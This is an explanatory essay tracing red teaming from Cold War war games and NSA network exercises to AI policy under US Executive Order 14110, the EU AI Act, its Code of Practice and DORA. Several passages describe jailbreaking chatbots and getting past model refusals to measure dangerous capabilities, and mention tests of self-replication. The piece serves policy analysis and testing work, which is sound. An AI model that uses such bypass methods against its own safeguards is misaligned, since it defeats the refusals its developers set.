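# Defining AI red teaming: from military and cybersecurity practice to AI policy

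## What a red team was before AI

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to act as its adversary, or to argue against its plans, so that the organisation can find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The term comes from the United States military during the Cold War, when "red" stood for the Soviet side in a war game and "blue" for the American side. The term later spread to computer security, where it refers to teams that break into their own side's networks, and then to AI policy. Critics of its use in AI policy cite these older meanings.

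"Red team" had more than one meaning before AI. Some red teams play an enemy, while others question the assumptions of a commander or an agency without playing one.

### Playing the enemy

The colours are much older than the term "red team". In 1824 a Prussian officer, Georg von Reisswitz, published the rules of a war game in which officers moved red and blue blocks across a map while an umpire decided who had won each clash. Writers often trace the colours to this game. For a long time afterwards, red did not stand for a fixed side. In American war plans of the 1920s and 1930s, Blue was the United States, Red was the British Empire and Orange was Japan.

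The term "red team" dates from the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the Pentagon's Sigma games, a series about the war in Southeast Asia, a blue team of American officials chose US policy and a red team responded as North Vietnam. In the Sigma game of September 1964, six months before the real bombing campaign began, simulated American bombing failed to make the North back down.

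The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, also distinguished the term from the practice in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It called the current use of "red teaming" relatively new but found much older examples of the practice. Between 1923 and 1935, for example, games at the US Naval War College showed that aircraft carriers could fight independently of battleships, and the result affected what the Navy bought.

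An exercise of this kind only works if the team playing the enemy is free to win. In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its plan to attack Midway, and the presiding admiral overruled the umpires when their decisions went against Japan. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, but the answer was vague and nobody pursued the question. In the battle, American carriers did appear there. The Board found a milder version of the same fault in Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002. The organisers had promised the opposing force some free play, but they controlled events so tightly that it had none.

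### Arguing against one's own side

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and achieved almost complete surprise, although Israeli intelligence had ample evidence of their preparations. Analysts had explained the evidence away because they assumed that no attack was coming. After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate unit, known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff wrote the best case they could against the prevailing assessment. They did not stage attacks or play the part of an enemy, and Israel did not call them a red team.

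The Pentagon did come to call such work red teaming. The Defense Science Board defined red teams as groups that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. The definition covered groups that played the enemy, devil's advocates, and even advisory boards of experienced outsiders. One of the Board's examples was a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which in 1998 examined the same data on foreign missiles as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. The Board admitted that the boundary between red teams and other management tools was not sharp, and on its account almost any critic with a mandate from senior leaders could qualify.

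The teams that played the enemy also varied. A US Navy team dating from the early 1970s looked for ways to find and threaten American missile submarines. Its members worked from physics and technical feasibility and did not try to think like Soviet officers. The missile defence agency ran another team, the Countermeasures Hands-On Program. For each mission, it gathered about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, gave them no classified information, and asked them to find a way round American missile defences using commercial software, standard machine tools and shop-bought electronics. They often built what they designed, and several of the devices flew in tests. The Board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result.

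The same doubt appears throughout the study. In his covering memorandum, the Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy they were supposed to criticise, and others were so far removed from the decision that nobody had to listen to them. The Board wanted military colleges to teach the subject. In 2004 the US Army opened a school for it at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, called the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. Its courses trained officers to question the assumptions in a plan, to see a situation as other cultures might, and to resist groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop doubting itself. Graduates usually advised their own commander's staff.

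### The move into computing

Computer security inherited the practice of playing the enemy. In the early 1970s the US Air Force had small groups of specialists, called "tiger teams", try to break into computers that it used or meant to buy. In 1974 two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reported how they had defeated the protections of Multics, a system that let many people share one machine and that the Air Force wanted for classified work. They had also shown that an attacker could plant a hidden entrance in it. Such attacks can prove that a system has a hole but not that it has none, because a team may fail to find one in the time it has.

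By the 1990s the Defense Department was attacking its own systems on a large scale. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs at its hearing *Cyber Attack* (1998) that one of the department's organisations had made 38,000 test attacks in 1995, of which 65 per cent succeeded and 63 per cent went undetected. These figures are a fair measure of how easily an attacker could get in, but not of whether an attacker who got in could stop troops from deploying.

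### Eligible Receiver 97

An exercise in June 1997 addressed that question. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for signals intelligence and code-making, supplied the red team. According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a study of the declassified records, the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces that wanted to change Washington's policies towards those countries. A blue team from several government agencies had to recommend responses. The computer attacks were part of a larger imaginary crisis that included a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking stations.

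The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* divides the computer attacks into a simulated phase and an actual one. Attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines were simulated, based on weaknesses that planners had assessed in the real systems. In the actual phase, between 9 and 13 June, the team attacked military computers at the Pentagon's command centre, four major commands and the military's supply agency. It broke into many machines, changed and removed data, interrupted email and shut off services.

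Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, then head of the NSA, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the defenders had no notice of the exercise and that the attackers used open sources and publicly available tools and stayed within American law. Richard Marshall, an NSA lawyer, recalled in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that he had to persuade a chain of officials, up to the attorney general, that the exercise would not bring down the internet, break any law or reveal the agency's methods. The exercise was kept so secret that the NSA's own security staff interviewed Marshall as a possible spy.

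According to the same article, the team gained full administrative control on more than 35 government networks. Minihan (1998), in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, concluded that fewer than thirty people with a nominal budget could do considerable damage to poorly defended systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recorded weaknesses in the defenders as well as the machines. The defenders had little ability to detect an attack, struggled to identify who was behind it, and made decisions too slowly to keep up. Byron's *Observation Report*, a set of notes by a Marine Corps general on the planning staff, describes a legal difficulty as well. Officials could not easily tell a string of crimes from an attack on the country, so they did not know whether the police or the military should act.

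Much of the public information about the exercise comes from its participants, and the red team's leaders campaigned for years to have the records released. They had an interest in the exercise being seen as important, but a real case soon supported their view. In February 1998 someone broke into a series of Defense Department systems, and for weeks officials could not identify the culprits. They were two sixteen-year-olds in California, perhaps with a tutor abroad. The Joint Chiefs judged that the episode confirmed the exercise's findings. If anything, the exercise understated the danger, since, as Minihan told the senators, a hostile state would have had better tools and more time.

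Slides from the weeks after the exercise, titled *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, show that the NSA had given about 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs the military's networks. NSA specialists were visiting the commands they had attacked, and the Joint Staff planned to test the repairs in later exercises. In December 1998, as Martelle recounts, the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending computer networks.

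### Penetration tests and red team exercises

The official US definition of a red team closely fits Eligible Receiver. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, reproduces it in its glossary entry *red team* from CNSSI 4009, the glossary for the government's national security systems. The definition describes an organised group with permission to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an enterprise's security posture, meaning the overall state of its defences. The group aims to improve those defences by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, called the blue team, under operating conditions. According to NIST's entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team defends over a significant period in a realistic setting.

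A penetration test is narrower than a *red team exercise*. The University at Albany's security glossary (2019) defines it as testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. In a red team exercise, as NIST's glossary defines it, the team tries to compromise the organisation's missions or business processes. The table shows how the two usually differ in practice.

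| | Penetration test | Cyber red team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the weaknesses in a system | Show what a realistic attacker could do to the organisation, and how well its defenders cope |
| Scope | A named application, system or network | The organisation's staff, procedures and sometimes buildings, as well as its computers |
| Surprise | Defenders usually know about the test | Defenders usually do not know; a few managers do |
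| Rules of engagement (the agreed limits on the testers) | Which systems they may touch, when and how | The same, plus which adversary they play and which tools that adversary would have |
| Report | A list of weaknesses, with repairs | The route the attackers took, the harm they could have done, and what the defenders noticed or missed |

The most visible difference between red teaming and penetration testing is surprise. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2023 SILENTSHIELD Red Team Activity Report*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked a civilian federal body in 2023 without notifying it, and shared the findings afterwards. Still, the two activities overlap. Penetration testers also imitate attackers, and Eligible Receiver produced a list of vulnerabilities, as any penetration test does. It was a red team exercise because the enemy had a purpose and the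 defenders had to respond.

### Four tests of an AI model

Applying the old definition to an AI system requires three more terms. A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, by what means and to what end. In Eligible Receiver, the threat model was three hostile states using tools from the internet to try to force a change in American policy. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A capability evaluation is a structured measurement of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, and it need not involve an attack.

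Developers and governments have applied the words "red teaming" to tests as different as these:

- **A jailbreak hunt.** The developer pays people to talk a chatbot into giving answers it should refuse. They improvise, and report whatever works.
- **An intrusion.** An authorised team tries to break into the computers that host a model and copy its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The security staff get no warning.
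- **A bias questionnaire.** Testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and score whether it treats groups of people differently.
- **A novice test.** People with no training in biology attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Some have the model's help and others have only ordinary internet search, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

The intrusion is clearly red teaming under the CNSSI definition. The intruders have permission, imitate an adversary, target an organisation's defences and try to surprise a blue team.

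Hunting for jailbreaks mostly falls outside the pre-AI meaning of red teaming. The testers attack how the model responds to its user, and a chatbot that gives out a recipe for poison leaves the company's networks as secure as before. A jailbreak does fit the older meaning when it is a step in an attack on the organisation, for instance when a tester persuades a customer-service chatbot to hand over other customers' records.

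The bias questionnaire does not count as red teaming because it has no adversary. The novice test includes an adversary in its threat model, an amateur who wants to make a weapon, but it is a capability evaluation because its participants attack nobody's defences and its result is a measurement.

The novice test would fit better under the Defense Science Board's wider notion of red teaming as deliberate challenge. The Countermeasures Hands-On Program used young engineers to answer much the same question about missile defence, namely how far people without specialist knowledge can get with what anyone can buy. The jailbreak hunt would also count, because it challenges the developer's belief that the model will refuse. The bias questionnaire would still be an odd fit, unless somebody had chosen the questions to prove the developer wrong.

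## The definition in US Executive Order 14110

Three and a half years before the US government defined AI red teaming, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for AI developers to give outsiders evidence for their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Its 59 contributors, from OpenAI, other companies, universities and policy institutes, made ten recommendations. One was that developers run red team exercises and share their methods. The contributors reasoned that developers often fail to foresee how a system will go wrong, and that people who did not build it may find it easier to think like an attacker.

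"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defined a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often carried out by dedicated teams that try to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. The definition covers both of the older practices, since Israel's devil's advocates attacked a plan and the Air Force's tiger teams attacked a technical system. In a footnote, the contributors explained that they kept to safety and security because those were the fields they knew, but accepted that red teams could examine other properties of AI systems. For bias, the paper separately proposed that developers pay outsiders who report it, much as software companies pay for reports of bugs.

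### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Red teaming entered federal policy without a definition. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House to carry out "internal and external red-teaming" of their models. The written pledge, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to models more powerful than any then released. It listed five subjects for testing: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. It also counted red teaming among "model safety and capability evaluations". A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeated the pledge in September.

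Readers supplied their own definitions of red teaming. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), described it as testing a system with adversarial techniques that exploit its deficiencies. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, described it as testing a system without the knowledge of the team that created it. SSTI's definition made surprise essential, as it had been in Eligible Receiver. Three months later, the government published a definition in which testers often work with the developers.

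### Section 3(d)

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 3(d) defines "AI red-teaming". The opening words of this definition nearly match those of the 2020 definition, but much of the rest differs.

| | Definition of 2020 | Section 3(d), 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" | "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" |
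| Target | "a plan, organization, or technical system" | "an AI system" |
| Testers | "often" dedicated red teams | "most often" dedicated red teams |
| Method | "an attacker's mindset and methods" | "adversarial methods" |
| Setting | Not specified | Often a controlled environment, "in collaboration with developers of AI" |
| Flaws | Not listed | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, "limitations", risks from misuse |

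The target in section 3(d) is narrower than in the earlier definition, which also covered flaws in an organisation. A red team finds such a flaw when it persuades an employee to hand over a password.

In every other respect the definition is wider. Testers can use adversarial methods, such as deliberately confusing prompts, without imagining any particular attacker, so a threat model is optional. Adversarial methods are optional too, because the definition mentions them only when describing what red teams "most often" do. The broadest term in the list is "limitations". A chatbot that makes mistakes in long division has a limitation, which ordinary arithmetic questions could reveal.

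### Red-team tests as a reporting duty

The order used the term for two purposes. Section 4.1(a)(ii) directed NIST to establish guidelines within 270 days to enable developers to conduct "AI red-teaming tests". Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

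Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), the reports had to include a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing" based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on four subjects:

- whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them;
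- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

The list closely resembles the one in the voluntary commitments. Bias is missing from it, although discriminatory outputs appear in the definition itself.

All four subjects concern what a model can do, so testing them is capability evaluation. Testing whether a model lowers the barrier to a biological weapon requires something like the novice test. Testers can check whether it can discover vulnerabilities by giving it programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds, which makes the model the attacker rather than the target.

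"Performance" is a natural word for tests like these, which produce scores, but an odd one for a red team's work. As with the tiger teams of the 1970s, a failed attack proves little. If testers spend a week failing to jailbreak a chatbot, the result depends on their skill and patience as well as on the model, so it is hard to compare with another company's result.

Elsewhere, the order used plainer terms for the same work. Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) directed NIST to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Section 4.1(b) directed the Energy Department to build "model evaluation tools" for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The same biology test could count as an evaluation under section 4.1 and a red-team test under section 4.2.

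Capability evaluation involves some adversarial work. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will score low until testers get past its refusals, so they may have to jailbreak it before they can measure its capabilities. The finding is still how much the model can do, and the jailbreak is only a means of measuring it. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the class of model subject to the reporting duty, fits the practice of bypassing refusals, because a model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

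The reporting clause blurred that distinction by also requiring companies to describe "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". "Performance" here presumably means something like safe behaviour, since writing better exploits would not count as an improvement. A company could then report an improvement after training its model to refuse more requests, even if the model's underlying ability had not changed.

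### The four tests under the order

The jailbreak hunt easily fits the definition in section 3(d). The developer organises the search, and the testers use adversarial methods to look for harmful outputs and ways to misuse the system. Although the testers improvise, the campaign is "structured" in any ordinary sense because it has recruits, instructions and a way to report results.

The bias questionnaire also meets the order's definition, although it did not meet the security definition in CNSSI 4009. It is a structured test, and "discriminatory outputs" are among the flaws listed in section 3(d). Its fixed questions are not adversarial, but the order's definition does not require adversarial methods.

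The novice test counts as red teaming under the order's definition, although a model that helps an amateur through a laboratory protocol is working as its designers intended, and people would not ordinarily call that a flaw. Section 3(d) includes "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system" among flaws and vulnerabilities, and the reporting clause treated tests about biological weapons as red-team testing.

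The intrusion is the only one of the four tests whose place under the order is uncertain, although it was also the only one that clearly met the older security definition. Section 3(e) defines an AI system as any data system, software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". A server running the model may meet that description, but the office network through which the intruders reach it may not. The security staff were not warned, but that does not exclude the test, because the order describes red teaming as only "often" done in collaboration with developers. However, the flaws it lists all concern how a system behaves or how people might misuse it, and theft of the weights is neither. The reporting duty covered theft separately, in section 4.2(a)(i)(B), which required companies to describe how they protected their weights.

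### The "umbrella term" objection

Soon after Biden signed the order, the US-based Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected to how broad the definition was. Its analysts Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out that the order's definition, unlike NIST's security definition, was not limited to security and did not require an attack. They called it "an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests".

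The group worried that officials might treat different security activities as interchangeable, so that an organisation might do one and neglect the rest. The definition arguably covered penetration tests, automated scans for known weaknesses, and bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer outsiders for finding faults. These activities share a purpose but differ in method, and one cannot replace another. The group also feared that so much attention to red teaming would come at the expense of other safeguards, such as incident response plans. It thought NIST's guidelines might narrow the definition's scope somewhat. Michael Feffer and colleagues later found that the order left key questions about such tests open.

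Geiger and Chopra welcomed the order's recognition that discriminatory answers, harmful advice and wrong calculations deserve testing, but they argued that the law did not clearly protect the people who do this testing. American copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, which lets researchers probe software without fear of a lawsuit. It was unclear whether getting a chatbot to produce discriminatory answers counted as security research. They wanted agencies to clarify the protections and extend them where necessary, and they criticised the order for leaving out independent researchers.

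The reporting duty also supports a broad definition. Before NIST issued guidance, companies had to report only the red-team testing they had conducted. Under a narrow definition, a developer could have withheld an alarming biology study on the grounds that it involved no attack, an excuse that Section 3(d) made much harder to use.

The same breadth is a weakness when the aim is to make companies test. A developer could run the bias questionnaire, which takes little effort and is repeatable, and truthfully announce that it had red-teamed its model, though nobody had tried to break it. The interim reporting clause did not prevent this, because it named four subjects but set no minimum amount of testing. A company that had done no tests on biological weapons had no results to send. The objection is therefore right that the definition was a poor standard for what companies should do, although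 it worked for deciding what they should disclose.

### After the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which also rescinded dozens of others. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. It also gave the White House budget office sixty days to revise its final memorandum on the government's own use of AI, a draft of which had used the broad definition.

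The revocation ended the reporting duty, but NIST had already published its own description of red teaming. In its July 2024 Generative AI Profile, a companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, NIST described AI red-teaming as an evolving practice in which exercises, often held in a controlled environment and alongside developers, identify adverse behaviour, show how it could arise and stress-test safeguards. Red teams could consist of experts, members of the public or both. NIST listed field testing, which includes experiments on how people use a system, as a separate activity, and the novice test looks more like field testing. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models were still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

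State legislators had also begun to use the term. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that discovered and corrected a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", as NIST defined those terms, and that followed NIST's risk framework or a comparable one. But NIST had published more than one definition. The law addressed algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. A red team in the CNSSI sense would test a company's network defences and have no reason to look for discrimination, so the legal defence makes sense only with a broad definition like the one in section 3(d). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has since intervened in a lawsuit that the AI company xAI brought against the law.

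A 2025 Texas law has a similar defence for companies that discover a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". It does not define either term or refer to NIST for their meaning, though another part of the defence mentions the Generative AI Profile.

The US government returned to AI testing with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order does not use the terms "red team" or "red-teaming". It directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary scheme, developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted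 partners.

CIO Dive, a trade publication, called the 2026 order "a striking about-face" for an administration that had abolished the duty to share safety tests. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, praised the plan for testing before release and noted that Biden's order had already advanced the idea. Both orders cover tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which the 2023 order called "red-team testing" and the 2026 order calls "benchmarking". The newer term is more accurate because officials need a score to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The 2026 process is also much narrower and would include neither the bias questionnaire nor the novice test.

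Outsiders have had little chance to judge the tests. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the still-confidential voluntary framework that supports the order.

Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mention monitoring, detection and "independent assessments", but not red teaming.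 The external layer resembles another proposal from 2020, in which Brundage and colleagues recommended work on third-party auditing separately from red team exercises, because an auditor checks whether a company's claims are accurate, while a red team looks for flaws the company has not thought of.

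## How the EU AI Act handles the term

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, nine months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The US order defined red teaming broadly and required companies to report on it. The AI Act requires a related activity, "adversarial testing", for the most capable models, but defines neither term. Companies have to rely on a voluntary code of practice for the details, and international standards bodies are working on their own document.

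### Article 55 and Annex XI

The duty to test falls on providers, mainly developers, of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do a wide range of tasks and are about as capable as the most advanced ones, so their failures or misuse could do harm across society. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can add others by decision. The training threshold is a tenth of the main US one.

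The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. Engineers generally use "adversarial testing" for tests whose inputs or methods are meant to make a model fail, but the Act does not define the term. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* lists 68 definitions, including "deep fake", "sandbox plan" and "testing in real-world conditions", but not adversarial testing or red teaming.

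The term "red teaming" appears in the EU AI Act's Annex XI, which lists the technical documents that providers must keep. Where applicable, providers must describe their arrangements for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The "e.g." means that red teaming is only one example of adversarial testing, so a provider could in principle use another method, such as software that generates thousands of hostile prompts, although many developers would call that red teaming too.

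Some websites misquote the law on this point. INNOQ's *Article 55*, for instance, adds "(red-teaming)" after "adversarial testing" under the heading "Legal Text". The addition, which is not in the official article, makes red teaming look like a synonym for adversarial testing rather than an example of it.

The Act also does not require outside testers, so a provider could use only its own staff. The recital that explains Article 55, in the Act's preamble, mentions adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

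### The Code of Practice

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission describes the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter promise to assess systemic risks fully before they release a model and to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at chosen points in its life.

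The code lists red teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarking, question-and-answer sets, other kinds of adversarial testing, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. The Wikipedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shortens the list to benchmarking, red teaming and human uplift studies. Signatories may choose the methods that suit the risk, but a company that ran only benchmarks would still breach Article 55, which requires adversarial testing.

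The EU's code treats red teaming as a kind of model evaluation, but not all government testers classify it this way. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, published a guide to capability evaluations that treats "red-team testing" as a separate activity outside its scope. The guide describes this testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and groups it with tests of safeguards.

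The code specifies the conditions for testing more exactly than the methods. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, such as virology for a biological risk. They also need enough time, computing power and access to the model, which may include a version without its usual refusals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's rule on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Testers must do this as skilfully as the people who might misuse the model, for example by giving it tools or training it further. Signatories must also write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Together, these rules come close to requiring a threat model, which the US definition had left optional.

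Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. One objection submitted by industry during the drafting was that the Act permits either internal or external testing, so the code should treat outside assessment as voluntary. The recital supports that reading of the Act. But signing the code is itself voluntary (Meta declined in 2025), and a company that dislikes the rule may try to show compliance by other means.

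Outside testing can still leave much of the judgement with the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement at Google DeepMind in which outside organisations chose their own methods, "ranging from qualitative red-teaming to quantitative automated testing". The company's experts then reviewed the outputs and rated the severity of the harms. For research after a model's release, signatories to the code agree not to take retaliatory legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. This partly addresses the concern Geiger and Chopra raised about American law.

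### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone and simplify the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Article 55 or Annex XI. It added definitions of small and medium-sized companies to Article 3, but no definition of red teaming.

The amendments did clarify the status of the codes. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal validity across the EU by formal act. It must assess whether the code covers the duties in Article 55 and publish its assessment. A recital adds that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signatory cannot assume it has met the law. Samwald and Bengio's chapter had already warned that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

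The amending law also used the term "red-teaming" in connection with a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, is subject to conditions on the systems' design and safeguards. Someone who tests whether a system will produce such images may produce some themselves. A recital therefore excuses legitimate use "in the context of red-teaming and evaluation activities" that check compliance with the ban, provided that national law offers a defence. Because the recital covers both activities, testers need not argue over which term describes their work, but it does not resolve the harder problem of who counts as a legitimate tester.

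The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them by demanding information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows the same delay for the article on fines. These can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

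The European Commission can now test models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request a model's weights, source code and access to the hosting infrastructure. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company knows about the evaluation, but the Commission can make it switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers try. Independent experts may do the testing, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous twelve months.

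These powers go well beyond what most outside testers get, but the Commission can use them only if it has the staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter argued, in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible, needed far more staff and money.

### A red team test with a definition

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), defines a red team test. DORA has applied since January 2025 and requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to withstand computer failures and attacks. Regulators select the most important firms, which must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least once every three years. DORA defines this testing as a framework that mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real attackers and delivers a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red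 team) test" of a firm's critical live systems.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the working rules. A small control team of the firm's own staff manages the exercise without telling the blue team. A separate threat intelligence provider researches which groups might attack the firm and how. The red team then spends at least twelve weeks carrying out attacks based on that research. Although its name includes "penetration testing", the exercise is much closer to Eligible Receiver than to an ordinary penetration test.

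| | AI Act and Code of Practice | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The provider's staff and, under the code, independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Outside testers or approved internal ones; the largest banks must use outsiders |
| What they test | The model | Live systems behind the firm's critical functions, and the people defending them |
| Against which threat | Systemic risks; under the code, testers match the skill of likely misusers | Attackers who pose a genuine threat to that firm, as described by intelligence specialists |
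| Who checks | The Commission, through documents and, if it chooses, its own evaluation | A financial authority, which approves the scope beforehand and certifies the test afterwards |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that a bank's supervisor knows which systems the red team will target before the attack begins, and can object if the bank has left out the vulnerable ones. The AI Act has no equivalent step, so the Commission may learn what a developer tested only when it reads the results.

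Tests based on real threats are also easier to design under DORA, because criminals attack banks every day and specialists can describe their methods in detail. Nobody has a comparable record of amateurs using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, so a test based on that threat has to rely more on guesswork.

### The planned international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing a technical specification on AI red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. Its scope includes terminology, so it may supply the definition that the Act lacks. It belongs to a series that adapts the existing software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Those standards cover how to plan, design, run and document tests. Applying them to red teaming would move the practice from improvisation towards written plans and records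 that others can follow.

Part 7 is still in development. A companion, Part 8, covers the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text. According to ISO, Part 8 builds on Part 7 and includes red teaming among its methods. In June 2026 Part 8 was at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered the project but had not yet reached a committee draft. Treating red teaming as a way to assess quality, including safety, suggests a much wider meaning than the one in DORA.

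Publishing the ISO technical specification would not settle the term's meaning in Europe. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are not ready for a full international standard. Under Article 55, only a European harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a company a presumption of conformity.

### The four tests under the Act

Searching for jailbreaks is adversarial testing of the model, and most people would also call it red teaming. It counts towards the Act's testing duty if the provider documents it and the testers look for systemic risks. That would include trying to get a chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, but not trying to get it to swear. The Act's reference to "standardised protocols" may limit how much testers can improvise, although the code of practice also asks for open-ended testing.

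The intrusion does not count, because the team attacks the computers around the model. A separate provision of Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. An unannounced break-in would test that protection well, but the article does not require one. If a bank ran the same exercise on its critical live systems, using real attackers' methods and with its supervisor's approval, it would qualify as a red team test under DORA.

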